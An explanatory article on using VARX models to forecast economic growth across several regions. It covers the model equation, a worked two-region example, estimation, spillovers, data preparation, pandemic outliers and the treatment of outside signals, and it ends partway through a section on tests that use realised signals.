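# VARX models for multi-region economic forecasting

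## How a VARX model forecasts several regions

A vector autoregression with exogenous variables, or VARX model, is a statistical model that forecasts several time series together. It predicts each series from that series' own recent past, the recent past of the other series, and outside variables such as an oil price or a business survey. Economists use it to forecast output, jobs, prices and interest rates. In regional work, the series usually measure the same thing in different places, such as quarterly employment growth in each of ten states. Information from other regions can improve a forecast, but using it adds coefficients that the forecaster has to estimate from a fairly short run of data, so it is often unclear in advance whether linking the regions will help.

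Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, brought the vector autoregression, or VAR (the same model without the outside signals), into economic forecasting. The large models of the time relied on restrictions about which variables could affect which, and Sims thought most of these were not believable. He instead had the system explain every variable and restricted little except the number of past quarters it used. He fitted separate six-variable systems to American and West German data, with no connection between the two countries. Christiano (2012) calls the paper the most comprehensive and influential of those in which Sims proposed VARs, work that later earned the Nobel memorial prize in economics.

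A year earlier, the Minneapolis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, had recommended the method to regional forecasters in its *Quarterly Review* (1979). Conventional models needed an extensive and complete data set, which regions rarely have, while a VAR could work with whatever series existed. In that issue, Anderson (1979) tried the method on data from the bank's district in *Help for the Regional Economic Forecaster*. The issue's introduction presented the resulting forecasts as more accurate, more frequent and much cheaper than those of standard regional models.

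### The forecaster's choice

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict next quarter's growth in two regions, North and South. The simplest approach is to fit a separate autoregression, or AR model, for each. The forecaster regresses North's growth on a constant and on North's growth in earlier quarters, then does the same for South. The forecast for North therefore uses no data from South.

Separate regional models can also include outside signals. The Minneapolis Fed has run similar models for the states in its district, combining the trends and recent movements of each state series with a forecast for the national economy. A national downturn then affects every state's forecast. But a factory closure in South that is too small to show up in the national figures still does not change the forecast for North, even if North supplied the factory.

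A joint system includes that channel because North's equation contains South's past growth and South's contains North's. It may not improve the forecast for every region. Bokun, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *FRED-SD*, compared five models of US state labour markets and found that a model containing several states predicted a state better when that state traded heavily with others.

### The equation

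The textbook chapter *Multivariate Time Series* builds a VAR out of single equations, which is the easiest way to see what it is. Take an AR model for North and add South's growth last quarter as a regressor. Do the same for South with North's growth. Stack the two equations on top of each other and the result is a VAR with one lag. With more regions, more lags and some outside signals, it becomes a VARX model:

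$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + B_0 x_t + \dots + B_s x_{t-s} + u_t$$

- $y_t$ is a column of $K$ numbers, the growth of each of the $K$ regions in period $t$.
- $c$ is a column of $K$ constants, one per region.
- $A_1$ to $A_p$ are tables of coefficients with $K$ rows and $K$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $A_1$ is the change in region $i$'s forecast when region $j$'s growth last period was one point higher and everything else was the same. Entries on the diagonal link a region to its own past, and the remaining entries link it to other regions.
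- $x_t$ is a column of $m$ outside signals, and $B_0$ to $B_s$ hold their coefficients, with $K$ rows and $m$ columns each.
- $p$ and $s$ are the lag orders, the number of past periods that the model includes for the regions and for the signals. Forecasters usually pick them with an information criterion, a score that sets fit against the number of coefficients.
- $u_t$ is a column of $K$ errors, the part of each region's growth that the other terms miss. The errors average zero and have no correlation from one period to the next, but errors for different regions in the same period may well move together. Their covariance matrix, $\Sigma_u$, records this: its diagonal holds the variance of each region's error and the other entries hold the covariances between regions.

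The simpler approaches are special cases of this equation, so choosing among them means deciding which coefficients to fix at zero and which to estimate. If every entry of the $B$ matrices is zero, the equation is a VAR. If all off-diagonal entries of the $A$ matrices are zero, it separates into regional models with outside signals. If both conditions hold, it reduces to a separate AR model for each region.

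Conventions differ on the timing of the signals. The SAS software manual *The VARMAX Procedure* starts them at the current period, as here, while *VARX-L* (Nicholson, Matteson and Bien, 2017) starts them one period back. To forecast a quarter with a model that includes $B_0$, the forecaster needs the signal's value for that same quarter.

The model uses an outside signal without explaining it, which assumes that the regions don't affect the signal. This is reasonable for a small economy and the world oil price, and Nicholson and colleagues note that VARX models are especially popular for small open economies. It is less reasonable for national employment if one of the regions makes up a third of the nation. Sims complained that many variables in the big models of the 1970s were "exogenous by default", meaning they were treated as outside signals without good reason to think that the rest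 of the economy didn't affect them.

### Two regions, two quarters

Let North be the first series and South the second, with one lag, one signal and no constants. The coefficients are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Growth this quarter is 2 percent in North and 1 percent in South, and next quarter's signal is 1. The best guess for the next errors is zero, so the forecasts are

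- North: 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5
- South: 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7

North's own past accounts for 1.0 of its 1.5 points, South for 0.2 and the signal for 0.3. South depends relatively more on North, which accounts for 0.2 of South's 0.7 points.

For the quarter after that, the forecaster puts the forecasts back into the equation in place of data. Lütkepohl (2015), in *Vector Autoregressive Models*, gives this recursion for a VAR and shows that, when the errors are independent over time, no other forecast from the same past data has a smaller expected squared error. That result takes the coefficients as known, which they never are. If the signal drops to 0 in the second quarter, the forecasts are

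- North: 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.89
- South: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.43

The signal still affects these numbers, even though the model contains no lagged signal. Its first-quarter effects of 0.3 in North and 0.1 in South carry over through $A_1$ and become 0.17 and 0.07 a quarter later. Nearly half of South's 0.07 comes from the signal's first-quarter effect on North.

An unexpected extra point of growth in North fades in the same way. One quarter later it adds 0.5 points to growth in North and 0.1 in South, then 0.27 and 0.09, then about 0.15 and 0.06. The eigenvalues of $A_1$ show how quickly shocks fade. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks a particular pattern of growth across the regions, and here the two eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.3. Each quarter, a pattern in which North has twice South's growth, as it does now, shrinks to 60 percent of its size,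 while one in which one region gains exactly what the other loses shrinks to 30 percent. Shocks die out because both eigenvalues are below one in absolute value, which *Multivariate Time Series* gives as the condition for a stable system with one lag. With an eigenvalue above one, the forecasts would grow without limit. This example has no constants, so its forecasts settle at zero growth once the signal stays at 0, whereas a fitted model would settle at some average rate for each region.

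### Estimating the coefficients

The forecaster can estimate the coefficients in $A_1$ and $B_0$ by ordinary least squares, one equation at a time. For North, this method finds the constant and coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors in North's equation over the sample. The forecaster then does the same for South, using the same regressors. To estimate $\Sigma_u$, the forecaster multiplies each pair of regions' residuals, the errors left over from the fitted equations, in each period and averages the products.

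When every equation has the same regressors, the forecaster can estimate each one separately by least squares without losing precision, even if the errors are correlated across equations. Lütkepohl notes that if the errors are normally distributed, these estimates are also the maximum-likelihood estimates. If the forecaster drops some regions from some equations, methods that use the correlation between errors may be more precise.

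A small fitted model in the SAS manual illustrates how precise such estimates are. It explains three annual series for GE using one lag of each and two variables from another firm. Each equation has six coefficients, estimated from 20 years of data. Of the nine coefficients on lagged GE series, only two are more than twice their standard error (the usual measure of how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample). The data don't rule out zero for any of the other seven, yet a forecast from the fitted model uses all nine.

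### Counting coefficients

Each equation has $Kp$ coefficients on past regional growth, $m(s+1)$ on the signals (the 1 is for the current period) and one constant. With $K$ equations the total is

$$K\,(Kp + m(s+1) + 1)$$

Ten regions with two lags, two signals and $s = 1$ need 10 × (20 + 4 + 1) = 250 coefficients, or 25 per equation. The same ten regions need far fewer if the forecaster keeps them apart:

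| Model for ten regions | Coefficients per equation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate AR models | 3 | 30 |
| Separate regional models with outside signals | 7 | 70 |
| VAR | 21 | 210 |
| VARX | 25 | 250 |

The outside signals add four coefficients to each equation, however many regions there are. The links between regions add another 18 in the ten-region model, and that number grows with every new region. With twenty regions, a VARX has 45 coefficients per equation and 900 in all. After allowing for the two lags, twenty years of quarterly data provide 78 usable observations per equation. That is about three per coefficient in the ten-region model and fewer than two in the twenty-region model.

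The number of coefficients has been a problem since the first VARs. Sims's six-variable systems already had 144 coefficients on lagged variables, and he warned that larger systems would need further constraints. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, count 333 coefficients for nine variables and four lags, and judge that macroeconomic data cannot provide reliable estimates of that many without further restrictions. Much of the later work on multi-region models consists of ways to avoid estimating every coefficient freely. Global VARs, for example, replace the separate lags of all the other regions with lags of one weighted average.

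### Spillovers, correlated shocks and common drivers

Regional growth rates tend to rise and fall together, but a joint model won't necessarily forecast better, because regions can move together in several ways and only some of them help to predict next quarter's growth.

A spillover is the predictive effect of one region's past on another region's future, after allowing for the second region's own past. It does not require anything to physically cross the border. In the example, the 0.2 in North's equation and the 0.1 in South's are spillovers, and they are the reason to build a joint system. The concept is close to Granger causality, which Lütkepohl describes as one variable's information helping to improve forecasts of another.

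Correlated shocks are forecast errors that tend to have the same sign across regions in the same period. Suppose growth next quarter is 1.9 in North and 1.0 in South, against forecasts of 1.5 and 0.7. Both errors are positive, and if that keeps happening, the covariance between them in $\Sigma_u$ is positive too. This covariance doesn't change next quarter's forecast, because the forecaster doesn't yet know either error. It widens the margin of error around a forecast for the two regions combined, because errors with the same sign add up instead of cancelling. A forecaster who sees North's figure a few weeks before South's can also use the covariance to update the forecast for South.

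A common driver is a national or global influence that affects many regions, such as a change in interest rates. If the forecaster includes it in $x_t$, the $B$ matrices capture its effect, as with the 0.3 and 0.1 in the example. If the forecaster leaves it out, a driver that affects both regions in the same quarter will look like correlated shocks, and one that affects North a quarter before South will look like a spillover from North to South. The model may forecast quite well using this apparent spillover until the timing changes.

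Canova and Ciccarelli (2013), in *Panel Vector Autoregressive Models*, make similar distinctions for groups of countries. Their general model has lags of every country in every equation ("dynamic interdependencies"), errors that correlate across countries ("static interdependences") and outside variables common to all countries. Researchers often leave out the cross-country lags when every economy is too small to affect the others but their shocks share a component. A standard growth model of small open economies gives this some support, because it implies correlated shocks without spillovers. Spillovers appear once the economies are large enough to affect one another and trade financial assets or intermediate goods. Regions of one country have supply chains and commuters that cross their borders, so a model with spillovers seems the more natural starting point for them, although the spillovers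 may be too small to estimate usefully.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual yardstick for comparing forecasts is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE. For one region and one horizon (the number of periods ahead, $h$), the forecaster collects $N$ forecasts, subtracts each from the growth that actually followed, squares the differences and averages them:

$$\text{MSFE}(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \left( y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h|t} \right)^2$$

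Here $\hat{y}_{t+h|t}$ is the forecast made in period $t$. Because errors are squared, one error of 2 points counts as much as four errors of 1 point. Errors usually grow with the horizon, and in a joint system they also spread between regions. North's error two quarters ahead contains the new shock to North, half of the previous quarter's shock to North and 0.2 of the previous quarter's shock to South, plus the effect of any mistake about the signal.

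Studies usually report the MSFE as a ratio to that of a benchmark, often an AR model, so a ratio below one means that the model beat the benchmark. Stock and Watson compared a three-variable VAR with separate AR models in forecasting American inflation, unemployment and interest rates between 1985 and 2000. They re-estimated the models each quarter, using only data up to the quarter of the forecast. They published the square roots of the MSFEs, so the ratios given here are calculated from the squares of their figures. The VAR's ratio was about 0.73 for the interest rate four quarters ahead and about 0.67 for unemployment eight quarters ahead, both large gains. It was 1 for inflation eight quarters ahead and about 1.07 for unemployment two quarters ahead, though the published figures have only two decimals and the true difference in the last case could be close to zero. Each equation in the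 VAR had 13 coefficients, and even the earliest forecasts used about 100 quarters of data, which is far more data per coefficient than most regional forecasters have.

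## Preparing regional data

The amount of data available to a regional forecaster depends mainly on the target variable. Lehmann and Wohlrabe (2014), in *Regional Economic Forecasting*, reviewed the published studies and found none that forecast a monthly output series, whereas labour-market figures came out monthly even for very small regions. Employment agencies produce those figures as a by-product of their work. The German agency, for example, records everyone who registers as unemployed. To measure a region's output, statisticians have to add up the value that every industry produces there and divide the output of firms that operate in several regions. Output figures are therefore often annual and published late. Twenty years of annual data give 20 observations, too few to estimate the 25 coefficients in even one equation of the ten-region VARX.

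Some forecasters convert annual output to quarterly figures, using a related quarterly indicator to estimate how output moved within each year. Lehmann and Wohlrabe recommend this, but it has risks in a multi-region model. If the same national indicator shapes every region's quarterly path, their figures will move together by construction. The spring figure also depends on the annual total, which was not yet available in spring. Residuals that are smooth within each calendar year but jump between years are a sign of this problem.

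*Real-Time Forecasting with a Mixed-Frequency VAR* (Schorfheide and Song, 2015) combines monthly and quarterly series without first converting them to a common frequency. The model treats monthly output as unobserved, requires its three-month average to match the published quarterly figure, and uses monthly series such as employment to help estimate the missing months. Its forecasts were better than those of a purely quarterly VAR at short horizons, but the gain faded at longer ones.

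Smaller regions have more commuters and suppliers crossing their borders, so links between them should be stronger. Schanne, Wapler and Weyh (2008), in *Regional Unemployment Forecasts with Spatial Interdependencies*, expected strong links among Germany's 176 labour-market districts for this reason. But a VAR with one lag would need 176 regional coefficients per equation, and they had only 108 months of data. A forecaster with so few observations has to restrict the coefficients or merge regions, and merging hides any links within the merged areas.

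Regions also differ in their seasonal patterns. Over a typical year, unemployment in the German districts varied by about 7 percent of its average in some urban areas and by up to two thirds in some tourist and farming areas. Unadjusted data can therefore produce false spillovers. If South's tourist season starts a month before North's, South's past values will help to predict North every year. Schanne and colleagues fitted a separate seasonal pattern to each district. Official seasonally adjusted series are easier to use, but statisticians revise them as later data arrive, so today's figure for a past month contains information that nobody had then. If either method fails to remove the seasonality, residuals will correlate with those from the same month or quarter a year earlier.

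### Publication delays and revisions

A fair test of a forecasting model uses only what the forecaster could have known on the day. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, set out what an American forecaster has at the end of each month in the second quarter:

| Forecast date | Latest unemployment rate | Latest GDP | Latest interest rates |
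|---|---|---|---|
| End of April | March | First quarter | April |
| End of May | April | First quarter | May |
| End of June | May | First quarter | June |

These delays mattered a great deal in 2020. At the end of April, the model predicted that second-quarter GDP would fall by 2.8 percent and that unemployment would average 5.2 percent. GDP actually fell by 9.4 percent, and unemployment averaged 13.1 percent. Most of the data available in April covered a period when the lockdowns had barely affected the economy.

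Publication delays can also reduce the benefit of regional links. In the example with North and South, South's latest growth adds 0.2 points to North's forecast. If South publishes a quarter later than North, the forecaster has to predict South's latest growth before using it, and a test that ignores the delay will overstate how much the link improves the forecast. Lehmann and Wohlrabe found that almost no regional study accounted for publication delays. They also report that revisions are larger for regional data than for national data, although this rests on one 1992 study of labour-market data.

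The remedy is to save a copy of the data at each release and test the model on those copies. If its errors are clearly larger on the saved copies than on today's data, tests on the revised data have overstated the model's accuracy.

### Unit roots and long-run relations

The next choice is whether to model levels, such as the number of jobs, or growth rates. It depends on whether shocks to the level fade. The simplest series in which they never do is a random walk,

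$$y_t = y_{t-1} + u_t$$

where this period's level is last period's level plus a new shock. Such a series has a unit root, meaning that one of its eigenvalues is exactly one. Taking differences, $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, leaves only the shock. With data in logarithms, the difference is approximately the growth rate.

Schanne and colleagues tested each German district for a unit root. In levels, a standard test could not reject one at the 10 percent level in 174 of the 176 districts. After they took monthly changes and removed seasonal averages, the number fell to 11, so they modelled changes. Another test, designed for seasonal data, still could not reject a unit root in 64 districts after differencing. Nine years of data cannot reliably distinguish a permanent shock from one that fades very slowly, so the errors are worth checking too. If a model in levels wrongly implies a return to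 the old average, its errors will keep the same sign for long stretches and grow with the horizon. Differencing a series that does return to its average tends to produce residuals that alternate in sign.

Two series with unit roots can still stay close to each other. Let $n_t$ and $s_t$ be the logarithms of employment in North and South. They are cointegrated if some combination of them, such as

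$$z_t = n_t - \beta s_t - \mu$$

keeps returning to zero. Here $\beta$ and $\mu$ are constants that describe the long-run relation, and $z_t$ is the gap from it. Migration between the regions might produce such a relation, but nothing guarantees it.

The forecaster can compare the possible models by writing a VAR in levels as

$$\Delta y_t = c + \Pi y_{t-1} + \Gamma_1 \Delta y_{t-1} + \dots + \Gamma_{p-1} \Delta y_{t-p+1} + u_t$$

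where $\Pi$ contains the effects of last period's levels and the $\Gamma$ matrices those of past changes. Outside signals enter as before. A VAR in levels estimates all of $\Pi$, and a VAR in differences sets it to zero. An error-correction model lies between them: it lets levels matter only through a few long-run gaps. With ten regions, $\Pi$ has 100 coefficients if the forecaster estimates it freely and only 19 if there is one long-run relation.

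In *Getting Back on Track*, Boug, Hungnes and Kurita (2024) fitted an error-correction model to quarterly Norwegian data from 1983 to 2019. In the long run, log consumption followed 0.79 times log income plus 0.21 times log wealth. When consumption was above this path, its own adjustment closed about 24 percent of the gap each quarter.

Suppose that North's employment is 5 percent above the level implied by its long-run relation with South, with $\beta = 1$. Each quarter, the gap lowers North's growth by 0.2 times its size and raises South's by 0.1 times. North's growth forecast for next quarter falls from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, South's rises from 0.7 to 1.2 percent, and the gap should narrow to 4.3 percent. But if North has permanently gained a new industry, there may be no gap to close. The model will then predict growth about 1 point too low in North and 0.5 points too high in South, and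 its errors will grow as the regions drift further apart. Persistent errors of opposite sign in two regions, roughly proportional to the supposed gap, suggest that the long-run relation is false. If the relation is real but the forecaster has left it out, the errors of the model in differences will correlate with the previous quarter's gap.

### False gains from regional links

Treating a persistent series wrongly can also distort the comparison between joint and separate models. Suppose that North's employment index is a random walk whose shocks have a variance of 1, and that South has no effect on it. The index stands at 110, and its sample average is 100. An AR model in levels with an estimated coefficient of 0.9 forecasts 109, because the coefficient moves the forecast a tenth of the way back to the average. Its expected squared error is 2, of which 1 comes from the new shock and 1 from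 forecasting a point too low. A joint model in differences with all its coefficients at zero forecasts 110, with an expected squared error of 1. The resulting MSFE ratio of 0.5 is due entirely to differencing, but it could be mistaken for a large gain from regional links.

Conversely, useful links between regions may look harmful if the joint model is in levels and the AR model is in differences. If North and South are cointegrated, differencing the data in both models discards the long-run gap between them, so the joint model may show no gain even though South's level would improve the forecast.

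To isolate the value of the links between regions, the forecaster should give the models with and without them the same transformation, trend and seasonal terms, and measure their errors on the same target. Forecasters have directly compared models in levels with models in differences for German regional labour markets.

### Boundary changes and reforms

A structural break is a lasting change in the level of a series or in how it behaves. Regional data have a kind of break that is rare in national data, because governments redraw regional boundaries. If a town with 10,000 jobs moves from South to North, the data show a boom in North and a slump in South, although no job has changed. The forecaster can detect such a break by looking for large residuals in two neighbouring regions in the same period, opposite in sign and equal when measured in jobs. The best repair is to recalculate the old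 figures for the new boundaries. Where that is impossible, the forecaster can merge the affected regions. Schanne and colleagues merged Berlin's labour-market districts, which had changed several times.

Policy reforms may shift a series in a similar way, for example by changing who counts as unemployed. In a model of growth rates, a one-time shift in the level leaves one large residual, which a dummy variable (a regressor equal to 1 in that period and 0 otherwise) can absorb. In an error-correction model, the same shift moves the long-run relation and produces a run of errors with the same sign until the forecaster adjusts the relation. Boug and colleagues had to allow for such a shift around the global financial crisis.

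A reform may also change the coefficients. Forecast errors then get larger after the reform, and estimates from before and after it differ. Discarding the earlier data can leave a short sample, which makes the estimates noisy. *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems* (Nocciola) shows that including data from before a break can improve forecasts under some conditions. Some forecasters average over several estimation windows instead of choosing one.

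Drifting coefficients are weak evidence of a reform. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović, 2025) shows that they also appear when a stable economy responds non-linearly to shocks and the forecaster fits a linear model. In American data, a few common factors explained most of the drift. Modelling those factors gave better forecasts than letting every coefficient drift independently.

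### The pandemic observations

The American unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, about a hundred times its typical monthly change. In a least-squares estimate, a few such months can outweigh decades of ordinary data. They can also create false spillovers between regions if lockdowns hit one before another. The signs of this distortion are a few residuals many times the usual size and coefficients that change sharply when the forecaster leaves those months out.

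In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) found that treating the months from March to May 2020 as ordinary data produced explosive responses to shocks in a monthly US VAR. They let the error variance change by replacing the error $u_t$ with $s_t u_t$, where $s_t$ is 1 before the pandemic, takes a separate value in each of March, April and May 2020, and then declines gradually towards 1. The estimates for those three months were about 17, 70 and 20, so April's shocks were typically 70 times their normal size. Dividing each observation by its $s_t$ before estimation gives April's squared error about 1/4,900 of the normal weight.

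Dropping the three months gave very similar coefficients, but in an earlier version of *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri objected that it "vastly underestimates uncertainty" because it assumes that shocks return to normal at once. In the published version (2022), they wrote only that it may do so.

Schorfheide and Song had by then tested both methods on real-time data. Their forecasts, with coefficients estimated on data up to January 2020, were poor in the second quarter of 2020 but from July onwards were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll. In 2021, dropping March to June 2020 gave point forecasts similar to those from the changing-variance method, but that method's margins of error were far too wide because its estimated variance fell too slowly. They recommend dropping the four months,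 though their evidence covers only 17 monthly forecast dates.

Adding a dummy for each pandemic period to every equation has the same effect on the coefficients as dropping the data for those periods. In *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia limits how much the dummies can absorb and finds that the best setting discounts most, but not all, of the pandemic signal.

None of these methods changes the values from which the forecast starts. Suppose that a lockdown has just cut growth by 10 points in both North and South. Even with the right coefficients, the model lowers next quarter's forecasts by 7 points in North and 5 in South, and 2 of North's 7 points come through its link to South. Boug and colleagues compared ordinary dummies with additive ones, which replace the extreme values with the model's own predictions, including where those values appear as lags. For Norwegian consumption from mid-2022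 to mid-2024, the square root of the MSFE was 0.049 with additive dummies, 0.096 with ordinary dummies and 0.083 with no correction. The data were in logarithms, so 0.049 is an error of about 5 percent. These forecasts started from the first normal quarter after the pandemic. When they started one quarter earlier, the figures were much closer, at 0.055, 0.069 and 0.057 in the same order. This is only one series, and consumption returned quickly to its earlier path. Additive dummies would do worse after a shock with lasting effects.

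More recent comparisons disagree about whether allowing variances to change improves forecasts. Kim (2025), in *Macroeconomic forecasting with outlier-robust VAR*, reduces the influence of any unusually large residual, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose dates in advance. For American forecasts made between March 2020 and June 2023, this cut the root MSFE of four-month-ahead payroll growth forecasts by 25 percent, but made little difference to most other forecasts. A model with changing variances and occasional outliers usually did worse than an ordinary VAR. Shang, Wang and Woźniak (2026), in *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions*, compared 19 models on American forecasts made from late 2020 onwards. One quarter ahead, models that let each variable's variance change over time generally beat similar models with constant variance. But point forecasts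 using Lenza and Primiceri's pandemic adjustment were only as accurate as those with constant variance one quarter ahead, and had errors about 6 percent larger one year ahead.

All of these tests used national data. For a regional model, dropping the worst months is a reasonable start, since it is easy and keeps those months from distorting the coefficients. Lenza and Primiceri's method multiplies every region's shocks by the same factor, which is doubtful if one region depends on tourism and another on government jobs. The forecaster can check the margins of error by counting how many outcomes fall inside them. A 90 percent band is too wide if it contains nearly every outcome and too narrow if it contains only half. The separate AR models need the same pandemic treatment as the joint model. Otherwise, the joint model may appear to forecast better because of its regional links when it has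 only handled April 2020 better.

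## Choosing outside signals and supplying their future values

The example with North and South assumed that the signal's next two values, 1 and 0, were known, but a real forecaster rarely knows them. An oil price may explain a region's past growth well and still barely improve the forecast, because the forecaster has to predict the oil price first. Researchers have tried many kinds of signal, including leading indicators for German regions and national and foreign indicators for Canadian provinces. For each signal, the forecaster has to decide whether the model can safely leave it unexplained and where to get its future values.

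### What "exogenous" has to mean

A VARX model has no equations for the outside signals it uses. Economists call these signals exogenous, but the conditions a signal must meet for estimating the model differ from those for forecasting with it.

Weak exogeneity concerns estimation. Given the past, the joint behaviour of the regions and the signal splits into two factors:

$$f(y_t, x_t \mid \text{past}) = f(y_t \mid x_t, \text{past};\, \theta)\; f(x_t \mid \text{past};\, \varphi)$$

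The first factor contains the regional equations, with coefficients $\theta$, and the second describes the signal, with coefficients $\varphi$. The signal is weakly exogenous if $\theta$ alone determines everything the forecaster wants to estimate and $\varphi$ places no restriction on $\theta$. The forecaster can then estimate the regional equations without modeling the signal or losing information.

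National growth can fail this condition because it includes the region itself. Suppose North accounts for a third of national growth and the rest of the country for two thirds, and the two are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. North's covariance with national growth is 1/3 and the variance of national growth is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, so a regression of North on the nation gives a coefficient of 0.6. This coefficient correctly describes how the two figures move together, and combining it with the best possible forecast of national growth gives the right forecast for North. But the rest of the country has no effect on North. If the government plans new spending elsewhere and the forecaster raises national growth by a point to allow for it, North's forecast wrongly rises by 0.6 points. Subtracting North's contribution from the national figure before using it avoids this error.

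Weak exogeneity can also fail in an error-correction model. If national employment and North's employment both adjust to the same long-run gap, the national series contains information about that gap, and a forecaster who estimates only North's equation does not use it.

Forecasting several quarters ahead with a separate projection of the signal requires something else, namely that there is no feedback from the regions to the signal:

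$$f(x_t \mid \text{past } x, \text{past } y) = f(x_t \mid \text{past } x)$$

In words, past regional growth doesn't improve a forecast of the signal that already uses the signal's own past. Suppose instead that an extra point of growth in North raises the signal by 0.2 a quarter later. Through the signal's coefficient of 0.3, this adds 0.06 points to North's growth that quarter, on top of the 0.5 from its own past. Two quarters ahead, the full response is 0.34, but a forecaster who projects the signal only from its own past would get 0.27.

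Weak exogeneity and the absence of feedback do not imply each other. An interest rate that the central bank sets in response to last quarter's growth may be weakly exogenous despite strong feedback. To check for feedback, the forecaster can regress the signal on its own lags and the regions' lags and test whether the regional coefficients are all zero. With ten regions and two lags, the test covers 20 coefficients, so it will often miss moderate feedback. Comparing out-of-sample forecasts of the signal with and without the regional lags is more informative.

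### Oil prices, national output and vacancies

| Signal | Weakly exogenous? | Free of feedback? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| World oil price | Usually, except for a major oil producer | Nearly | Forecast it separately or assume a path |
| National output | Doubtful if the region is a large part of the nation | Only for small regions | Subtract the region, or put the signal inside the VAR |
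| Regional vacancies | Unlikely within the same quarter | No | Use published lags, or put the signal inside the VAR |

The oil price comes closest to meeting both conditions, but there can still be feedback in the forecasting sense even if no region influences the oil market. If world demand affects an exporting region before it affects the oil price, that region's growth will help predict the price.

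National output has an additional problem when the model's regions make up the whole country, because it is then a weighted average of the series the model forecasts. Suppose North and South are equal halves of a nation and the signal is national growth. The forecasts of 1.5 and 0.7 percent imply national growth of 1.1 percent, but the forecaster supplied a value of 1 percent. The discrepancy could be much bigger in a larger model.

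Vacancies in North probably fail both conditions. New orders lead North's firms to advertise jobs and raise output in the same quarter, so the same-quarter coefficient mixes the effect of vacancies with the effect of orders. Strong growth also leads firms to advertise more jobs later. Last quarter's vacancies can still be a good predictor, but the forecaster shouldn't project vacancies on their own and treat the result as given.

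### Where the future values come from

*Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) defines a conditional forecast as a projection of some variables given the future path of others. An unconditional forecast assumes no knowledge of any future path. The forecast of 1.5 percent for North is conditional on a signal of 1, but it becomes unconditional if the forecaster has to predict the signal too.

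The easiest solution is to use only values that are already available. If the model includes the signal's lags but not its current value, next quarter's forecast needs no future data. Similarly, a signal that leads regional growth by two quarters can be used to forecast two quarters ahead if it is published promptly. The drawback is that the forecast can't reflect changes in the signal during the quarter being forecast.

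If the current value matters too much to drop, the forecaster can predict the signal separately, with an AR model, a futures price or a professional forecast. This takes little effort and works well when the regions have little effect on the signal, but errors in the signal's forecast carry over to the regional forecasts. A signal forecast that is one unit too high raises North's forecast by 0.3 points in the same quarter and, as in the original example, by 0.17 points a quarter later.

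Putting the signal inside the VAR allows for feedback. In the ten-region model with two signals, each regional equation still has 25 coefficients: two lags of 12 series and a constant. The system needs two more equations, so the total rises from 250 to 300. The increase is modest with two signals but grows quickly with more. Nicholson and colleagues point out that a VARX has fewer coefficients than the corresponding VAR, which suits a forecaster who wants to forecast only some of the series. A compromise is to give each signal an equation with only its own lags. This needs fewer coefficients but again rules out feedback.

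The remaining option is to assume a path. The software in *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026) lets the user do this for the Polish labour market, either by entering three years of values for the outside variables or by fixing the path of GDP inside the model and forecasting the rest. The two methods can give different forecasts. When GDP is inside the model, a path above the model's own forecast implies unexpected shocks, and if positive shocks to GDP usually come with lower unemployment, those shocks also lower the unemployment forecast. The model has no shocks for an outside variable, so the variable's assumed path affects the forecast only through its coefficients.

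Scenarios are useful for questions such as what happens to North if oil stays expensive. They are a poor substitute for a forecast because a wrong assumption that persists causes larger errors than a single miss. If the assumed signal is one unit too high in every quarter, the error in North's growth forecast rises from 0.3 to about 0.71 points.

### Direct and iterated forecasts

The forecasts for North and South are iterated, meaning that each one feeds into the next. Written out for North two quarters ahead, the forecast is

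$$\hat{y}_{N,t+2} = 0.27\, y_{N,t} + 0.18\, y_{S,t} + 0.17\, x_{t+1} + 0.3\, x_{t+2}$$

With growth of 2 and 1 and signals of 1 and 0, the result is again 0.89. Both signal values are for future periods, so the forecaster has to predict or assume them.

A direct forecast avoids this. The forecaster regresses growth two quarters ahead on today's data,

$$y_{t+2} = c^{(2)} + A^{(2)} y_t + B^{(2)} x_t + e_{t+2}$$

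and fits another regression for every other horizon. Suppose the signal tends to halve each quarter. Then $x_{t+1}$ is on average $0.5x_t$ and $x_{t+2}$ is $0.25x_t$, and with enough data the regression for North will find a coefficient of 0.17 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.16 on today's signal. The forecaster never has to write down a model of the signal. If the regions affect the signal, the coefficients in $A^{(2)}$ include that effect too.

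The drawback of direct forecasting is estimation error. A ten-region model with 25 coefficients per equation needs 250 new coefficients for each horizon, and the forecast errors overlap because a shock next quarter affects growth both one and two quarters ahead. Iterating the one-quarter model makes better use of a short sample if that model is right, but if it omits something important, iterating compounds the mistake and the direct regression may do better. Direct forecasts seem most attractive when the signal is hard to predict and the forecaster cares about only one or two horizons.

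### Tests that use realised signals

It is tempting to test a VARX by giving it the values that the signal actually took. This makes the model look more accurate than it would have been in use. Suppose North's own shock has a variance of 1, the error in the signal's forecast has a variance of 4, and the two are independent. With realised signals, North's expected squared error one quarter ahead is 1. With forecast signals it is

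$$1 + 0.3^2 \times 4 = 1.36$$

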